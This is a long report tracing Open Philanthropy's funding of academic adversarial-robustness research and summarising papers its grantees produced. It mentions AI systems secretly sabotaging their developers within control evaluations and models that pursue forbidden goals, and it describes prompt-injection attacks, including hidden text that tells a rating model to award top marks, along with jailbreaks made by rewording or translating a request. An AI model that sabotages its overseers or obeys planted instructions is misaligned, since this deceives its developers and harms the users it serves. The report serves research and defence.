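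Gleave's case shows how large the second bracket could be. He became a fellow in the fifth year of his PhD at Berkeley, when he was already working on value learning and adversarial robustness. The fellowship cannot have introduced him to alignment, although it may have helped him finish his PhD or given him time to plan FAR AI. Hendrycks, too, was already trying to measure alignment. A funder that is better at spotting people like these will have fellows who look more impressive, but its money may have changed less.

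A better comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed out. If the reviewers ranked their candidates, the lowest-ranked fellows should closely resemble the highest-ranked applicants they rejected, so a later difference between the two groups would mostly come from the award. The first four rounds alone produced about 1,100 unsuccessful applications, but there appears to be no public list of the applicants who came close. Open Philanthropy would have had good reason to keep their names private.

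Even with the names, the comparison would be weak. Taking three people from either side of the cut-off in each of the five years would give two groups of 15. If 40% of each group became alignment researchers on average, the typical chance difference between the groups would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{15}+\frac{0.4\times0.6}{15}} \approx 0.18,$$

or 18 percentage points. A fellowship that truly raised the rate by 10 points would be almost impossible to distinguish from one that did nothing. The near-misses may not have gone without support, either. Because Open Philanthropy considered fellowship applicants for its early-career funding, it may have paid for some of the very people it had turned down. Comparing them with the fellows would then underestimate what its money achieved.

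Many fellows could also have completed their PhDs without the award. Clare Lyle (2020) was a Rhodes Scholar, Lydia Liu (2019) had a Microsoft fellowship, and Maddison already worked at DeepMind while he was a student. At least nine fellows studied under professors whose research Open Philanthropy was already funding. Hendrycks and Frances Ding, for example, became fellows five months after their supervisor, Steinhardt, received his grant for students. If Steinhardt would otherwise have paid them from that grant, their fellowships let him support other students. That might still have been useful, but the fellowships' effect would then have been to fund those other students, who wouldn't appear on a list of fellows.

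The fellows are best placed to say what the award changed, but they have said little in public. Gleave wrote in his Foresight Institute profile that he was fortunate to have the funding, but did not describe what he would have done without it. A survey of former fellows would help, though they might overstate the importance of an award they were grateful for. Funders could avoid that bias by adding just one question to the application form, asking all applicants about their plans before they learn the result.

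## What did safety funders do after the 2021 grants?

After 2021, Open Philanthropy made few grants like the twelve it had made that year. Only two of the recipients appear to have received further money from it for robustness research, and it left adversarial robustness out of its next large call for proposals, which closed in January 2022. It returned to adversarial inputs in 2025 with a call worth about $40 million, but by then it wanted research on large language models that competently pursue goals their developers tried to forbid. These choices are the closest thing to a public assessment of the 2021 grants, though staff turnover and the rise of language models make them hard to interpret.

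### A call for alignment research

In Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, the funder offered up to $1 million for projects lasting up to two years. Anyone could apply until 17 January 2022, three months after Schmidt's robustness grant, as long as the project fitted one of four directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks, such as a system scoring well by doing something its designers did not intend
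- improving human feedback on tasks that are too complex or slow for people to judge unaided
- interpretability, which means working out how a network produces its answers
- truthful and honest AI, meaning systems that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe

Adversarial robustness was not on the list, but the background section did discuss a form of distribution shift. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote it, worried that a system might keep its abilities in unfamiliar conditions but use them to pursue the wrong goal. A classifier that misreads a road at night fails differently, because it loses its ability. A robustness researcher could have argued that the two failures were related, but would have had to spell the argument out. Every applicant had to explain how the project would help prevent the failures that Beckstead and Bergal described, or otherwise make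 power-seeking AI less likely to take control from humanity. Open Philanthropy promised to examine those explanations critically.

Beckstead and Bergal thought the research "would be pursued more fruitfully by researchers who understand our background views" about alignment. They cautioned that others at Open Philanthropy might not agree. Still, Beckstead had investigated two of the 2021 robustness grants, and the remark suggests that he expected less from professors who accepted safety funding without much interest in the reasons for it.

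In April 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded $14,459,002, about 2.7 times the total of the twelve robustness grants. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, 19 of them at universities or similar institutes. Open Philanthropy was therefore still willing to fund academics, but it now asked them for more specific work. None of the twelve robustness researchers is among the 24, though they may not have applied. Two of the recipients had been funded through earlier programmes. Ruth Fong was in the first class of fellows, and Michael Wellman won one of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 awards.

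Open Philanthropy also monitored these projects more closely, requiring grantees to send a three-page report every six months. It said it would not renew the grants but might invite the best researchers to apply for larger ones. It later gave one grantee, David Bau of Northeastern University, another $562,128 for research on interpreting language models.

### The robustness grants that followed

Open Philanthropy continued to fund some robustness research, making four more grants for robustness in 2022 and 2023, and a fifth on the closely related question of how neural networks generalise.

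| Recipient | University | Award | Date | Funded in 2021? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | July 2022 | Yes |
| Chaowei Xiao | Arizona State | $200,000 | August 2022 | No |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | 2023 | Yes |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | 2023 | No |
| Tom Goldstein | Maryland | $350,000 | After November 2022 | No |

The five grants add up to $1,582,235, or 29% of the 2021 total. Open Philanthropy gave Raghunathan three years of support for work on adversarial examples at Carnegie Mellon, where she had become a professor. The date of that grant comes from Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Research on Adversarial Examples* (2026). Xie's smaller award was for two graduate students, according to Open Philanthropy. For Bethge's grant, Open Philanthropy reused its phrase from 2021, "as a means to improve AI safety",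 again without explanation.

Goldstein's grant is weaker evidence of Open Philanthropy's own priorities, because Open Philanthropy was partly rescuing researchers whom another funder had chosen. Longterm Wiki's *University of Maryland — Research on Neural Network Generalization* records that the grant came from a call for applications from grantees of the FTX Future Fund. That fund gave away money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and collapsed with the exchange in November 2022.

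Nineteen months after the award, Xiao had spent less than 10% of his three-year grant, when an even pace would have used just over half. He moved to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the remaining $180,707 went with him, according to a March 2024 update to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*. He might have had trouble hiring a student, or had other money to spend first. Either way, the grant had paid for very little research by then, so the date of an award can be a poor guide to when it had any effect.

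The other ten recipients from 2021 appear to have received no follow-on robustness grant. They are Mądry, Schmidt, Brendel, Tsipras, Santurkar, Wagner, Song, Kolter, Jia and Hein. Jia is the least certain case, because Longterm Wiki lists a $512,000 grant to his university in 2024 but not its purpose.

Open Philanthropy has given no public reason for stopping. It may have been disappointed with the research, but there are other possible explanations. Tsipras and Santurkar were early in their careers and might have moved on anyway. Most of the grants seem to have been meant to last about three years, so they would have come up for renewal around 2024, when few of the people who had chosen them may still have worked there. In *New roles on my team*, the head of the technical safety programme described staff turnover in 2022, followed by a period of full-time work on rescue grants after FTX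 collapsed. Open Philanthropy's fellowship for doctoral students also took its last class in 2022. The funder would probably have found time to renew more than two of the 2021 grants if it had considered them a great success, but the small number of renewals is only weak evidence that it was dissatisfied.

### Sharing the choice with a government agency

Open Philanthropy made its largest commitment to university reliability research in this period through the National Science Foundation. It recommended $5 million for the agency's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, almost as much as its twelve 2021 grants combined. The agency planned to spend $20 million over two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024.

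The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) sets out the rules. A "learning-enabled" system is any system that includes machine learning, such as a self-driving car or a tool for diagnosing disease. Applicants had to explain in plain English what it would mean for the whole system to be safe, and state their assumptions about its surroundings. They also had to propose a way to measure how far the system met that standard, and test that method by rigorous simulation or on a working system. Evidence could be mathematical, empirical or both. Teams asking for more than $800,000 had to plan experiments on an actual system, or the agency would return their proposals unread.

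The agency excluded two kinds of work that had been common in robustness research. It would not pay for projects that improved safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy on standard tasks. It also said that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope", perhaps because it had other budgets for security. The second exclusion is striking because Open Philanthropy, which co-funded the programme, had supported Dan Boneh's group in 2018, expecting machine learning security to matter a great deal for AI safety. Work on robustness to rare events and new conditions was still eligible, and the agency's list of unwanted behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is an alignment failure.

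Open Philanthropy gave up most of its control over who received the money. The agency ran the peer review and made the decisions, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe, read unsigned reviews and see the projects' yearly reports. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. In return, the programme had the standing of a federal competition, and the government planned to contribute about three dollars for every philanthropic dollar. One drawback was that the agency did not apply Open Philanthropy's 10% cap on overhead.

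The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* summarises the 11 projects funded in the first round. The awards averaged about $990,000, three times the usual robustness award of 2021, though several were shared between universities.

| Universities | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting inputs unlike the training data |
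| Princeton | Watching robots and cars, and stepping in when they become unsafe |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Keeping power systems safe in rare conditions |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safety guarantees for systems that learn by trial and error |
| Pennsylvania | Trial-and-error learning that obeys precise safety rules |
| Harvard | Theoretical guarantees for generative AI |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Helping autonomous systems adapt to unknown obstacles |
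| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Linking a system's design to what it meets in use |
| Virginia | Finding rare but realistic scenarios that make self-driving cars fail |
| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Assessing the safety of autonomous systems |
| UCLA, Illinois | Checking and enforcing constraints on what AI programs generate |

Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania won one of the awards for a project on "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes the project's two phases. Before a robot is deployed, the researchers train it for problems they can predict, by randomly varying its surroundings or by adversarial training on the worst conditions they expect. Once deployed, the robot should detect when it meets something outside its training, and balance staying safe against learning more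 about it. The researchers then use the new data in the next design.

Matni and Pappas also want a mathematical theory of which data matter most for safety. For example, a four-legged robot learns little from hours of walking on flat ground but a lot from slipping once on oil. They planned to test their ideas on such a robot in a search-and-rescue exercise with unpredictable terrain and weather.

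This is good reliability research, but it is not closely related to alignment. The robot's goal is never in doubt, so the project can't help with a system that has learned the wrong goal. The method also depends on being able to collect data from failures and try again. Matni said he was "okay with losing a few robots" on the way to a reliable design, which is reasonable for robots in a field, but safety funders worry most about failures so severe that nobody could try again.

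The Harvard project is closer to alignment. Its researchers set out to develop methods with theoretical assurances that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT "will not stray from their intended behavior", and the project's title mentions the long term as well as the near term. That aim overlaps with the definition of alignment, but the project relies on checks and fail-safes, which might contain a system with bad goals without correcting those goals. The UCLA and Illinois team also mentioned aligning AI with human values, alongside preventing bias. On a generous count, alignment was an explicit aim of two of the 11 projects. Most of the others dealt with robots, vehicles and similar machines.

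The agency chose more projects in a second round in 2024, and in February 2025 the investigators from both rounds met in Philadelphia at a workshop that Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives no total for the second round. It explains the first round's choice of subjects by the investigators' backgrounds. Most came from control theory, formal methods or the study of machines run by software, fields with long experience of proving that aircraft and robots will stay within safe limits. The partnership thus brought new academics into contact with safety funders, but most had no particular background in language models, so the workshop's organisers also invited researchers in machine learning theory and language processing.

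Participants at the meeting criticised the robustness research that philanthropists had supported in 2021. They thought many methods relied on "narrow and artificial threat models", such as a limit on changes to pixels, whereas the practical dangers to a vision system are rain, fog and alterations to the scene itself. Some also feared that designers who overestimate the worst case will build overcautious systems, which could be less safe. Yet the meeting devoted one of its four working groups to attacks and defences, which the agency had ruled out as a subject two years earlier. By 2025 people were discussing AI agents that use software tools and browse the internet, and it was hard to discuss the safety of these agents without considering who might manipulate them.

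### Robustness returns in 2025

Open Philanthropy reached a similar conclusion that year. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) announced that the funder expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. It placed adversarial machine learning first among five groups of topics, and four of its eight favourite areas belonged to that group. It argued that making the chance of a catastrophic failure low required teams of attackers and defenders. Applicants could start with a 300-word summary and request between $50,000 and $5 million. The deadline was 15 April, but according to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy kept the form open until July for people it had asked to revise their summaries.

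Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 areas, explains in detail a distinction the funder had left unstated in 2021, between competent and incompetent failures. A model fails incompetently if it misunderstands a request or makes a mistake, and competently if it takes a series of effective steps toward a goal that its developers tried to rule out. Open Philanthropy wanted research on competent failures. By this standard, a classifier that mistakes one animal for another is of little interest. The funder expected incompetent failures to fade as models improved, but this is open to question, because superhuman game-playing programs had remained easy to beat with the right tricks.

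Open Philanthropy also said it cared more about what goes wrong when nobody is attacking a model than about whether an attacker can make it misbehave. It still wanted research on attacks, but often with a different kind of attacker. In a control evaluation, for example, one team plays an AI system that is secretly trying to sabotage its developers, and another team tries to get useful work out of the system or detect the sabotage. In research on backdoors, the attacker may change anything inside the model, and the defender has to notice when the hidden behaviour is triggered. Both kinds of research have a threat model, as earlier robustness research did, but the adversary may be the model itself.

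The guide is blunt about adversarial training, the defence that made Mądry's group famous. When developers apply it to language models, it "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities". One of the alternatives that Open Philanthropy proposed to fund keeps the central idea and moves the attack inside the network. In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes the numbers that the network computes partway through its work. If h is the part of the network before that point and g the part after it, the goal is

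$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the response the developer wants, and δ is the attacker's change to the model's internal numbers. This is the 2017 formula for robustness, with δ applied inside the model instead of to the input. A developer no longer has to find the prompt that would cause a disaster, which may be impossible when there are so many prompts. The weakness is the limit ε, because a rare and dangerous prompt might produce internal numbers far outside it, and many of the points within it might not correspond to any prompt.

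Some readers thought the call still missed the main problem. One commented on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* that few of the areas were about making an AI system do what its developer intended, and that the main exception was "alternatives to adversarial training". An older complaint had been that robustness had too little to do with alignment. The reader thought most of the other areas would evaluate models or build up basic science that might pay off later. The same reader conceded that much of the missing work needs very large models and suits companies better than universities, but thought academics should attempt it anyway. Another reader doubted that such work would add much, since companies would adopt only the methods that made their models more useful.

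Several universities have announced awards since the call, though they do not always link the awards to it. Furong Huang at Maryland received $1 million to study language models that refuse a forbidden request but answer it when it is reworded or translated, according to TRAILS's *Huang Awarded Open Philanthropy Grant to Study Evasive AI Behavior*. Huan Sun of Ohio State received funding to study gaps in how language models reason, such as learning a fact in one direction but not in reverse, according to a notice on Granted AI. Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi received $412,500 to train groups of AI agents on examples of safe and unsafe behaviour so that they learn unwritten rules, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

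Two of the awards continue the older robustness research most directly. Lin Li and Yarin Gal at Oxford have a $371,000 grant until July 2027 to work on latent adversarial training. The University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant* explains that they want to restrict the attacker to internal states that a real prompt could produce, because training against impossible ones makes models overcautious. Open Philanthropy had suggested almost exactly this project in its guide. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026) reports that Andriushchenko, the 2022 fellow who helped build RobustBench, received $1 million for his new safety and alignment group in Tübingen.

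Open Philanthropy is providing another $12 million to researchers through FAR.AI, a nonprofit led by former fellow Adam Gleave. FAR.AI considered only researchers whom experts had nominated. Its *Grantmaking* page lists a project by Florian Tramèr on poisoned training data, stolen models and instructions hidden in a model's input. Tramèr, now at ETH Zurich, was the student involved in Boneh's 2018 gift. People from the early grants and fellowships were thus receiving later funding, and Gleave was helping distribute it.

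### Where the money was going by late 2026

Universities had become a small part of a much larger budget. Spending on technical safety research rose from $40 million in 2024 to an expected $130 million or more in 2025, according to *Technical AI Safety Roles at Open Philanthropy* (2025). Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the total, including security and field-building, at $351 million for 2025 and over $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving, about 30 times what the twelve robustness laboratories received in 2021. Other grants the funder cites as ambitious include more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI, neither of which is a university.

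Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. That belief weakens the case for funding doctoral students, who take about five years to finish. The funder has continued its old strategy of recruiting eminent academics in at least one case, approving $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, to set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staffing has also limited funding for professors. In a job advertisement, Coefficient Giving said its technical team had only three grantmakers and that with more it might reopen the 2025 call, perhaps permanently.

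Other safety funders have taken up some of the academic work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that concentrates on university research, gave about $10 million in 27 AI safety grants in 2025 and may give $20 million in 2026. One of its grants funds Sun's work on protecting computer-operating AI agents from adversarial attacks. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has raised £27 million with its partners for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for its first round and chose 60. None of these totals separates robustness from other safety research.

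## What did the funded laboratories find?

Open Philanthropy's grantees proved limits on what an attacker could do to small image classifiers, trained larger classifiers to resist attacks better, and found a way to expose weak tests of robustness. In the only work on language models, one group trained them to ignore most hostile instructions hidden in text. These results are technically solid, but none of them helps to give a system the right goal.

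The findings come from five papers whose authors thank Open Philanthropy. None is from Mądry's group, which received the largest robustness grant of 2021, so they don't show what that grant paid for.

### What an acknowledgement proves

A grant page lists a lab head and an amount, but usually not the papers that followed. Authors thank their funders in the papers' acknowledgments, just before the references.

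Raghunathan and colleagues wrote that awards from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy had "partially supported" their 2018 paper on certified defences. They thanked the same funders later that year in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). Two members of that team also worked on *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), which lists each author's funders. Lab heads who received robustness grants in 2021 co-wrote the other two papers: Wieland Brendel worked on *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022), and David Wagner on *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024).

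| Paper | Likely route of Open Philanthropy's money | Other funders thanked |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Liang's grant | Future of Life Institute, Hertz Foundation, National Science Foundation |
| *Semidefinite relaxations* | Liang's grant | The same three |
| Carmon and colleagues | Liang's grant and Raghunathan's fellowship | Google, Stanford, National Science Foundation, Sloan Foundation, US Office of Naval Research |
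| Zimmermann and colleagues | Brendel's grant | German research ministry, German Research Foundation, a Max Planck graduate school |
| Chen and colleagues | Wagner's grant | National Science Foundation, OpenAI, Google, IBM, US Department of Homeland Security and three others |

An acknowledgement is good evidence that a funder's money reached someone who worked on the paper. It doesn't show how much money they received, what it paid for, or whether the same research would have happened without it.

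Liang's grant from Open Philanthropy began in July 2017. Raghunathan and colleagues finished the first version of their paper within about four months of that date, since they mention that a rival method came out shortly afterward, in November 2017. Open Philanthropy had been discussing research plans with Liang since March, but the project may well have been under way before the main grant began.

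Credit is also difficult to divide between funders. Roland Zimmermann did his research for the 2022 paper at Google, where two of his three co-authors worked, so Open Philanthropy's contribution through Brendel may have been small. Chen and colleagues thank nine funders in the StruQ paper, so adding up each funder's successes could count that paper nine times.

A missing acknowledgement proves even less. The January 2018 preprint of the first certified-defence paper has no acknowledgements, but the conference version names both safety funders. Zimmermann and colleagues left Open Philanthropy out of their project page and their June 2022 preprint but added it in the conference version. A list of funded papers compiled from preprints would have missed both.

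### Proving that an attack will fail

The 2018 guarantee for handwritten digits was an error rate of at most 35% when an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.1. The proof bounds how far an attacker can move the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. An attack succeeds if it pushes the margin above zero.

For a linear classifier, the largest possible rise is ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. In a neural network, the gradient replaces the weights. It measures how quickly the margin changes as each pixel changes, and it can be different for every image. Some earlier defences had made the gradient small at the original image, but the margin curved sharply just beyond it, and stronger attacks got through. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore used the largest gradient anywhere within the attacker's reach:

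$$f(\tilde{x}) \;\le\; f(x) + \epsilon \max_{x'} \|\nabla f(x')\|_1.$$

Here f is the margin, x is the original image and x̃ is the attacked one. The maximum is over every image x′ the attacker could produce, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, one for each pixel.

Finding that maximum exactly would take too long, so they simplified the problem twice. Each hidden unit in the network passes on changes at a rate between 0 and 1 that depends on the image. They first let every unit take any rate in that range, even in combinations that no real image would produce. The worst combination then depends only on the network's weights, so a computer doesn't have to search again for each image. Finding that combination is still very hard, so they replaced the search with a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.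 Its answer is never smaller than the true one. Solving it took about ten minutes for each pair of digits, or eight hours for a whole network.

The first simplification can make a safe image look unsafe. Suppose an image has a margin of −0.3 and the attacker may change one pixel by 0.1. The network has two hidden units, and each, while active, raises the margin by twice any increase in the pixel's brightness. One is active only when the pixel is bright and the other only when it is dark, so they are never active together. The margin can therefore rise by at most 0.2, to −0.1, and the attack fails. The bound is calculated as if both could be active at once, which gives a rise of 0.4, to +0.1, so the image gets no certificate.

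The bound was too loose to be useful on networks trained with other methods. An adversarially trained network of the same size had an error rate of only 11% under a strong attack, but the bound could guarantee only a much higher rate. The researchers therefore trained a network to lower the bound itself. The strong attack caused about 16% errors on that network, so its true worst-case error is between 16% and the certified 35%.

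The follow-up paper closed most of this gap. Its method considers the hidden units together. A typical unit computes z = max(a, 0), where a is the unit's input, and one can write this rule as three conditions:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge a, \qquad z(z-a)=0.$$

The third condition means that z equals either 0 or a. It involves products of the network's internal numbers, which make the problem hard. The method replaces each product with a separate unknown and requires these unknowns to satisfy some of the relationships that hold among actual products. This carries information from one unit to the next.

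A small example from the paper shows the benefit. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range from −ε to ε. One unit computes z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and the other computes z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0). Each unit can reach 2ε, but not at the same time, because z₁ reaches it only when x₂ = ε and z₂ only when x₂ = −ε. The largest possible value of z₁ + z₂ is 2ε. An older method based on linear programming bounds each unit separately and gives an upper bound of 3ε for the sum. The new method gives (1 + √2)ε, about 2.41ε.

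The three researchers compared the methods on 1,000 digits, again with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The attack column in this table gives a lower limit on the true worst-case error, and the other columns give upper limits.

| Network | Errors under a strong attack | Original 2018 bound | Linear-programming bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to lower the 2018 bound | 15% | 35% | 97% | 20% |
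| Trained to lower the linear-programming bound | 18% | 93% | 22% | 20% |
| Four layers, adversarially trained | 9% | Not applicable | 100% | 18% |

The last row matters most. Nobody had trained that network to be easy to certify, and the linear-programming method could prove nothing about it, but the new method proved that the network would get at least 82% of the digits right under any attack within the limit. This suggests that adversarial training gives some real protection and doesn't merely hide a network's weaknesses from known attacks.

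Certifying each digit took about 25 minutes on a four-core computer, so 1,000 digits would take 17 days. The four-layer network had only about 182,000 weights, while the smallest language models in common use have billions. The researchers wrote that standard software could not handle the larger convolutional networks normally used for images. Randomised smoothing later eased this limit, but in 2022 Zimmermann and colleagues still judged certified defences less robust in practice than adversarial training.

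A certificate needs a precise set of allowed inputs and a precise definition of a wrong answer, and this requirement is a bigger obstacle to using these proofs for alignment than size is. Both are easy to state for digits, but an attacker can rewrite a whole paragraph of text without changing its meaning, and *Semidefinite relaxations* acknowledges that such changes had no good mathematical description. There is also no agreed mathematical definition of deception or of a harmful plan. A proof about a language model's behaviour would be extremely valuable if someone could state what to prove, but this research doesn't help anyone state it.

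### Training on images without labels

Adversarial training works on larger networks than these proofs could handle, but it needs much more data than ordinary training. In a simplified mathematical model, Ludwig Schmidt and his colleagues had shown how large the difference can be. Suppose n₀ labelled examples are enough to train a reasonably accurate ordinary classifier, and each example has d features. Leaving out constants, the number needed for a robust classifier is larger by a factor of

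$$\epsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_0}}.$$

If ε is 0.1 and there are a million features for each of the n₀ examples, the factor is 10. People have to be paid to supply labels, so this looked like a serious barrier.

Carmon and colleagues, who included Schmidt and Liang, proved that in this model the extra examples don't need labels. The reason is that robustness mostly asks for stability: a classifier should give the same answer for an image and for slightly altered copies of it. Checking this does not require the right answer. The loss they used for neural networks has one part for accuracy and another for stability:

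$$L_{\text{robust}} = -\log p(y\mid x) \;+\; \beta \max_{x'} D\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

The first part is small when the network assigns a high probability to the label y. In the second part, D measures how much the network's probabilities differ between the image x and the worst altered copy x′ that an attack can find. The number β sets the balance between the two parts.

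They train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, use it to predict labels for the unlabelled ones, and then train a new network on both sets with the robust loss. The first classifier doesn't have to be robust, because they only use it on unaltered images.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 labelled training images. They added 500,000 unlabelled photographs from the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, using a classifier to pick relevant ones. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

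| Training method | Correct, no attack | Correct under the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Adversarial training first on another large image set | 87.1% | 57.4% |
| TRADES, the robust method they built on | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Unlabelled images without robust training | 96.4% | 0% |

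The gain over TRADES was 7 percentage points, and accuracy on ordinary images also rose. The last row shows that extra data alone gave no protection. A second experiment, on photographs of house numbers, measured how much the missing labels reduced accuracy. Training on 73,000 labelled images gave 75.3% accuracy under attack. Adding 531,000 unlabelled images raised it to 86.0%, and including their true labels raised it only to 86.4%.

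The method has diminishing returns to unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10, the first 100,000 unlabelled images gave roughly half the benefit of all 500,000. The best network still misclassified more than a third of photographs that an attacker had altered in ways a person would barely notice. Uesato and colleagues independently developed a very similar method at the same time and got comparable results, so the field would probably have had the idea without Open Philanthropy's grantees.

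The work took a productive approach to image robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, among practical defences without proofs of robustness, only adversarial training and its variants had held up over time. One of the variants they cited trained on computer-generated images, which is another way of getting more data. Adversarial training has worked less well for language models, and the Oxford project on latent adversarial training is still trying to fix that.

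The idea could apply to language models, since a developer who doesn't know the right answer to a question can still check whether a model answers two versions of it consistently. That would be useful where people can't judge the answers themselves, a central problem in alignment. But the guessed labels come from the first model. If that model has learned a slightly wrong version of what people want, robust training will teach the second model to make the same mistake more consistently. The method helps a system apply a concept consistently once somebody has taught it roughly the right one.

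### Checking whether an attack was strong enough

All the attack results above share a weakness, since a failed attack could mean either that the network is robust or that the attack was poor. By 2022, researchers had proposed hundreds of defences, and later attacks had broken most of them. Fuxin Li's detector was an early example of a defence that was later broken.

Zimmermann and three colleagues compared a claim of robustness to a mathematical theorem. A reader can reject a proof by finding a mistake in it, without showing that the theorem is false. But critics of a defence were normally expected to break it, which is much more work. The researchers wanted a quick way to show that the evidence for a defence was bad.

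Their idea was to plant a failure and see whether the attack could find it. For each test image, the procedure has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the image, some well inside the attacker's limit and some exactly at it.
2. Keep the defended network as it is, except for its last layer. Train a new last layer to put the original and the inner copies in one class and the copies at the limit in another.
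3. Check that the new layer sorts all of them correctly. Every copy at the limit is then an adversarial example, because it is within the attacker's reach and the network puts it in a different class from the original.
4. Run the attack that the defence's designers used. If it can't find an adversarial example that certainly exists, its failure against the original defence means little.

They also tried random changes, with about as many attempts as the real attack. If random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack, the planted failure was too easy to find, and passing the test proves nothing.

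The researchers applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences. An evaluation passed if its attack found the planted failure at least 95% of the time, and 11 failed. The researchers mostly chose defences that others had already broken, so the result doesn't show how often published evaluations fail in general.

The two defences that nobody had yet broken are better evidence, because both failed the test and both turned out to be weak. For one, the designers' attack found the planted failure only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and his co-authors found in the code that part of the network was changing its behaviour during the attack. After they fixed this and gave the attack more steps, the network's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 60% to 1% or less. The other defence relied on a detector meant to reject altered images, but its designers had tested it with an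 attack that ignored the detector. Under an attack that accounted for the detector, accuracy fell from the reported 99% to below 12%.

For detectors, the researchers added a reversed version of the test, in which the attack has to find an altered image that the detector rejects. An attack that isn't designed to account for the detector might pass the normal version by luck, but it would probably fail the reversed one.

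The test missed two bad evaluations. In one, the designers had given a good attack the wrong goal. It tried to change whatever answer the network gave, so when the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted-failure test can't reveal this mistake, because the network it builds always starts with the right answer. In the other evaluation, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder. An attack therefore needs to pass the test, but passing doesn't guarantee that it is strong.

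This paper may have the most useful lesson for alignment, although its experiments only involve images. Developers often test an advanced model by asking a team to make it misbehave. If the team finds nothing, the model may be safe or the team may have searched badly. Planting a known fault, such as a backdoor, in a copy of the model would help to show which is true. The paper's exact procedure would need major changes for this use, because it depends on small distances between images and on a simple last layer that sorts them into classes. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals included research on backdoors, but that doesn't show that the call drew on the paper.

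Planted faults have another limitation, because a team could become good at finding them and still miss a fault that arose naturally during training. This matters less in the image test, where the researchers keep nearly the whole defended network, including any mechanism that obstructs the attack. For language models, nobody knows whether planted and natural faults look alike.

### Teaching language models to ignore hostile instructions

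Wagner's grant came in 2021, when most robustness research was still about images. By 2024 his group was working on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. For example, if an employer uses a model to rate job applications, an applicant could add a sentence in tiny type telling it to give the top score, and the model might follow that instruction. In this threat model, the company that built the model and the developer who wrote the rating program are trusted, but the person who supplied the text is not.

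Chen and colleagues traced the problem to the way language models receive the developer's instructions and the untrusted text as a single piece of writing. Early telephone networks had the same flaw. They sent control signals over the same line as people's voices, so a caller could get free calls by playing the right tone into the handset. Engineers fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

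StruQ separates instructions from data in two ways. First, before the input reaches the model, a program marks where the instructions end and the data begin, using special symbols that the model processes differently from ordinary text. The program also deletes these symbols from the untrusted data so an attacker can't forge them. Second, the researchers train the model to follow only the instructions in the first part. Half of the training examples are normal. In the other half, the researchers insert an instruction from another example into the data, and the correct response is to carry out the original task and treat the inserted instruction as ordinary text.

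This is a form of adversarial training, but it uses simple attacks that people wrote by hand. The researchers tested StruQ on two open language models, Llama and Mistral, and counted an attack as successful if the model obeyed the hidden instruction.

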